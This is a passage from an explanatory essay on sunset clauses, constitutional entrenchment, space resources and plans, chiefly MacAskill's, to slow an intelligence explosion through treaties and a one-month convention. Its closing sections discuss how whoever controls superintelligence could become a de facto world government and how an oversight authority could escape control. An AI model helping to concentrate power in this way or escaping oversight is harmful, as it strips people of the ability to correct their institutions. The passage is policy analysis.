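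According to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976, but enthusiasm had faded by the 1990s and several states repealed or replaced theirs. It calls the research on the laws' effectiveness mixed. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* describes legislators as rubber-stamping most of the laws that came up for renewal.

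Emergency laws are a closer parallel to the decisions that worry MacAskill, because governments make them quickly and they can restrict basic freedoms. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, studied laws against terrorism and Covid-19 and found that sunset clauses often failed to end such measures or to prompt a serious review. Few legislators may attend the debate on renewal, and those who do may have little time or information. Molloy and his co-authors recommend appointing an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature before it votes.

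A sunset clause can help a bad law pass, because doubtful legislators tell themselves they can reconsider it later. Suppose a harmful law has a 40 per cent chance of passing if it is permanent and an 80 per cent chance if it is temporary, and that nobody repeals permanent laws. If legislators renew temporary laws three-quarters of the time, the sunset clause raises the chance of being stuck with the law from 40 to 60 per cent. The clause lowers that chance only if legislators refuse renewal more than half the time.

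Some supporters of temporary laws never intend them to end. In 2001 the United States Congress passed tax cuts that were due to expire at the end of 2010, and their Republican supporters soon tried to remove the expiry date. Congress extended the cuts in 2010 and made most of them permanent in January 2013. Molloy and colleagues quote the legal scholar Manoj Viswanathan, who regards sunset clauses in tax law as a way around budget limits. Jacob Gersen, who studied temporary legislation passed after the 11 September 2001 attacks, also sees political drawbacks to such legislation, but concludes that it should be the norm in some policy areas.

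Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that violated the constitution. The act was due to expire on 1 April 1937, but by then Hitler had banned every other party, and a parliament of his supporters renewed it in 1937 and again in 1939. In 1943 he extended it himself. The expiry date was useless because the act had given Hitler's cabinet control over the people who would decide on renewal.

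### How long constitutions last

Most constitutions end sooner than their drafters intended. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2006), an early draft of their research, counted 736 national constitutions written since 1789. On average, 14.9 years passed between a constitution's entry into force and its suspension or replacement, and the median was eight years. Constitutions typically lasted 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and less than ten in Africa. Haiti and the Dominican Republic together produced almost a tenth of the total.

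Half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years, according to the University of Illinois's description of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), while the publisher's description puts the median at nine. By either figure, the typical constitution lasts no longer than Jefferson wanted. But he wanted citizens to replace constitutions after deliberating, and many have ended in other ways. In Thailand, soldiers overthrew the government and scrapped the 1997 constitution when it was nine years old, although citizens had helped to write it and many experts admired it.

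Elkins and colleagues think that long-lasting constitutions generally help democracy. Citizens can stop a ruler from exceeding his powers only if enough of them act together, which requires them to agree on what counts as a violation. A constitution can provide that agreement, but only once citizens know it well and care about it, which takes time. The rules that let people correct everything else may therefore work best if they seldom change. Elkins and colleagues add that few countries apart from France have remained stable democracies while regularly replacing their constitutions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a country in turmoil is likely to lose both its constitution and its democracy.

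A constitution can last because it is easy to change. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports on a paper by Ginsburg and Melton, who found that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years. Norway's had lasted 200, which they credited to its flexibility. One case can't establish a general rule, but the explanation makes sense, because people have less reason to overthrow a constitution that no longer suits them if they can amend it.

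### Rules that nobody may amend

Because of the Enabling Act, Germany's Basic Law of 1949 was designed to stop any future parliament from abolishing democracy by a legal vote. A two-thirds majority in both chambers can amend most of the Basic Law, and legislators have done so more than sixty times. But Article 79 forbids any amendment that affects the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which protect human dignity and make Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all public authority comes from the people. It also protects the division of the country into states and their role in making laws.

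The German clause is uncomfortably similar to the Corwin Amendment, which would also have stopped later majorities from changing their minds, but the two protect different things. The Corwin Amendment would have protected slavery, which denied millions of people any say in whether it continued. The German clause mostly protects the means by which people discover and correct mistakes, such as elections, courts and government under the law. It would therefore help Germans to change a policy they came to believe was a terrible error.

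That defence does not cover everything in Article 79, which also protects the division of Germany into states. A country can correct its mistakes without being a federation, as France does. Yet if Germans decided after long reflection that the states were a mistake, they could not abolish them by amendment. The one alternative is Article 146, under which the Basic Law ceases to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people comes into force, although lawyers dispute whether a new constitution could drop the protected principles.

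The clause also depends on people to interpret and enforce it. In 1957 Germany's constitutional court held that the Basic Law allowed sex between men to be a crime. Sixty years later, after judges and legislators had come to read much the same text differently, parliament allowed same-sex couples to marry. That change might have been impossible if an AI system had enforced the Basic Law as its drafters understood it, in the way Finnveden and his co-authors describe.

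So the German clause is not a lock-in in their sense, because many different futures remain likely under it. It could become one if enforcement became perfect. Anyone who wants to entrench openness in a world with such technology should protect as little as possible and leave later generations free to reinterpret those protections.

### Space as an open question

Nobody yet owns the Moon, the asteroids or other stars, so people can still decide whether and how to divide them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any country to claim territory there and allows all countries to explore and use space. It doesn't clearly settle whether a company may own what it digs up, though an American law of 2015 allows this. Any member can also withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice.

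MacAskill gives two reasons for delay. The first is that a country or company with a temporary lead within the solar system could make it permanent by outgrowing all its rivals, without attacking anyone, because the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. The second is that almost all the resources anyone will ever use are beyond the solar system, and the first division of them might last.

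MacAskill suggests several ways to keep the decision open. Governments could ban certain uses of space resources or require international approval for them. They could also agree on rules that take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. A new law or treaty might require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, unless inspectors had confirmed that the purpose was scientific. He thinks such a clause could pass today without much resistance, because hardly anyone expects it to matter soon.

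The lack of interest is also why governments don't discuss such rules seriously, and they may not have long once they start. If the space economy doubled every six months while Earth's stayed constant, it would grow from 1 per cent to 100 per cent of the size of Earth's in a little over three years. Intelsat's members took about four years to negotiate and ratify their definitive agreements, although much less was at stake. The 1 per cent threshold would therefore work only as a trigger for rules that countries had already agreed on.

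Delay would also be harder to agree on if one country expected to win. A November podcast from Forethought (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use this lead to keep rivals out of space. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, expects the United States to build the capability to do so but refrain from using it. Rivals might respond with jamming, hacking or attacks on launch sites. A country that could keep everyone else out would have less to gain from a treaty, so the best time to negotiate is before anyone has that power.

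### Whether anyone could slow an intelligence explosion

Slowing AI development would delay many irreversible decisions at once. MacAskill sees two main reasons to doubt that governments could do it. Software can improve without any visible change in the physical world, so a law against improving it too quickly would be hard to enforce. And if either the United States or China slowed down, the other might speed up.

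The second problem is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first.

| | China goes slowly | China goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **United States goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States goes fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

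If the two countries choose only once, each should go fast. They then get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

MacAskill is more hopeful because the two countries would choose their pace repeatedly. Each would probably find out through spying if the other sped up, and could respond. Suppose that after every round there is a 90 per cent chance of another, and that if one country cheats by speeding up, both go fast from then on. A country that keeps to a slow pace can expect a total payoff of 30, while one that cheats gets 5 at once and can expect only 9 afterwards, for a total of 14.

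This works only if a burst of speed cannot give the cheater a permanent lead. With such a lead, it would get 5 in every later round and could expect a total of 50. Cheating would then be worth more than cooperating if it had a more than 44 per cent chance of producing that lead. MacAskill recognises this temptation, since progress at the peak of an intelligence explosion might be fast enough for a country to overtake its rival before the rival noticed. Repeated choice therefore helps most while a country that falls behind can still catch up, which favours making agreements early.

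It also favours agreements about things that change slowly and everyone can see. MacAskill suggests limits on how many chips or power stations countries build each year. If one country exceeded its limit, the others would have months to respond before the extra chips or power stations made much difference.

His other reason for hope is that political leaders have a lot to lose. An economy that doubled every six months would be very destabilising, and people in power seldom want to gamble on a new world order. He adds that 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. The expected share is the same in both cases, so this is persuasive only if leaders dislike risk. A government that cares mainly about being ahead of its rival might prefer the gamble.

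A country with a secure lead could slow down without anyone else's agreement. It could also share its lead. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill wants such a project to have at least a short monopoly, because being able to pause even for a few months at a time could be extremely valuable.

### A month to negotiate

MacAskill detailed his proposed global convention in an article listed under 26 January 2026 in Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*. The United States would commit in advance to pausing its most advanced AI development for one month once a panel of experts judged that an intelligence explosion was beginning. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital beings, the protection of democracy and further AI development. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably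 paused too. MacAskill expects the United States to keep the final say, and compares this to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the United States largely wrote.

The plan turns a gradual process, in which no moment seems right for action, into a single event that politicians can prepare for. It also schedules the pause for when negotiators would know most about what they were facing and would have better AI systems to advise them. Because the pause is short, a country with a lead of more than a month would still be ahead when it ended.

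But a month is very little time, given that the interim Intelsat agreements took two years and covered only satellites. MacAskill replies that most of the work on a new constitution often happens before the delegates meet, and that the convention could extend itself. The convention might also do better to aim only for interim agreements, each with a firm expiry date. Countries would then need to agree only on what to forbid for the next few years, and could leave questions such as the rights of digital beings until they understood them better.

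The timing could also go wrong. If the lead were only a few months, even a month might be too much to give up. If the explosion took days or weeks, it would be over before the delegates arrived. The panel might also declare an explosion that never came, and few governments would then attend a second convention. Other countries would also have to trust the United States to keep its promises, even if it expected to have overwhelming power soon afterwards.

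Some researchers want governments to act sooner and more strictly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning dangerous AI research by law and verifying compliance in several ways. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. Collingridge's dilemma applies here too, because the agreement would be easiest to enforce now, while MacAskill's convention would be better informed later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

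### Removing the body that slows everyone down

Every plan for slowing AI creates or strengthens some authority, and that authority might be hard to remove. MacAskill warns that whoever controls superintelligence could gradually become something like a world government, even if nobody intended it. The board of an international AI project would decide whom the system obeyed, which would give the board power over much else if the system did most of the world's work.

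He therefore prefers a coalition of democracies that balance each other, a fully global project, or one leading country in which power is spread across several companies and institutions. He also wants armies to buy AI from more than one supplier, and developers to build systems that obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could use their role in supplying advanced chips to insist on a share of control, at least in the early stages.

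Expiry dates help only if the people who decide on renewal remain independent. The American share of Intelsat's votes fell partly because the United States still wanted other countries to cooperate. Hitler did not depend on an independent parliament, so the Enabling Act's expiry date did not restrain him. An authority over AI would be more like Intelsat if its members kept their own computing centres, inspectors and armed forces, and if its powers lapsed unless most members voted to renew them. But members with that much independence could also leave and resume the AI race, so making the authority easier to remove would also make it less reliable at slowing them down.

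This trade-off depends heavily on how long the body has to last. In the earlier example of an enforcing authority, humanity was safer with it unless the chance of it becoming a permanent tyranny exceeded about 26 per cent. Suppose each five-year term carries a 2 per cent chance that the authority escapes its members' control. The total risk is about 8 per cent over 20 years, which would be acceptable on those figures, but it passes 26 per cent after 75 years and is practically certain over ten thousand. Such an authority might therefore be a reasonable temporary measure for getting through a dangerous transition, but it would be a very bad way to protect a long reflection.
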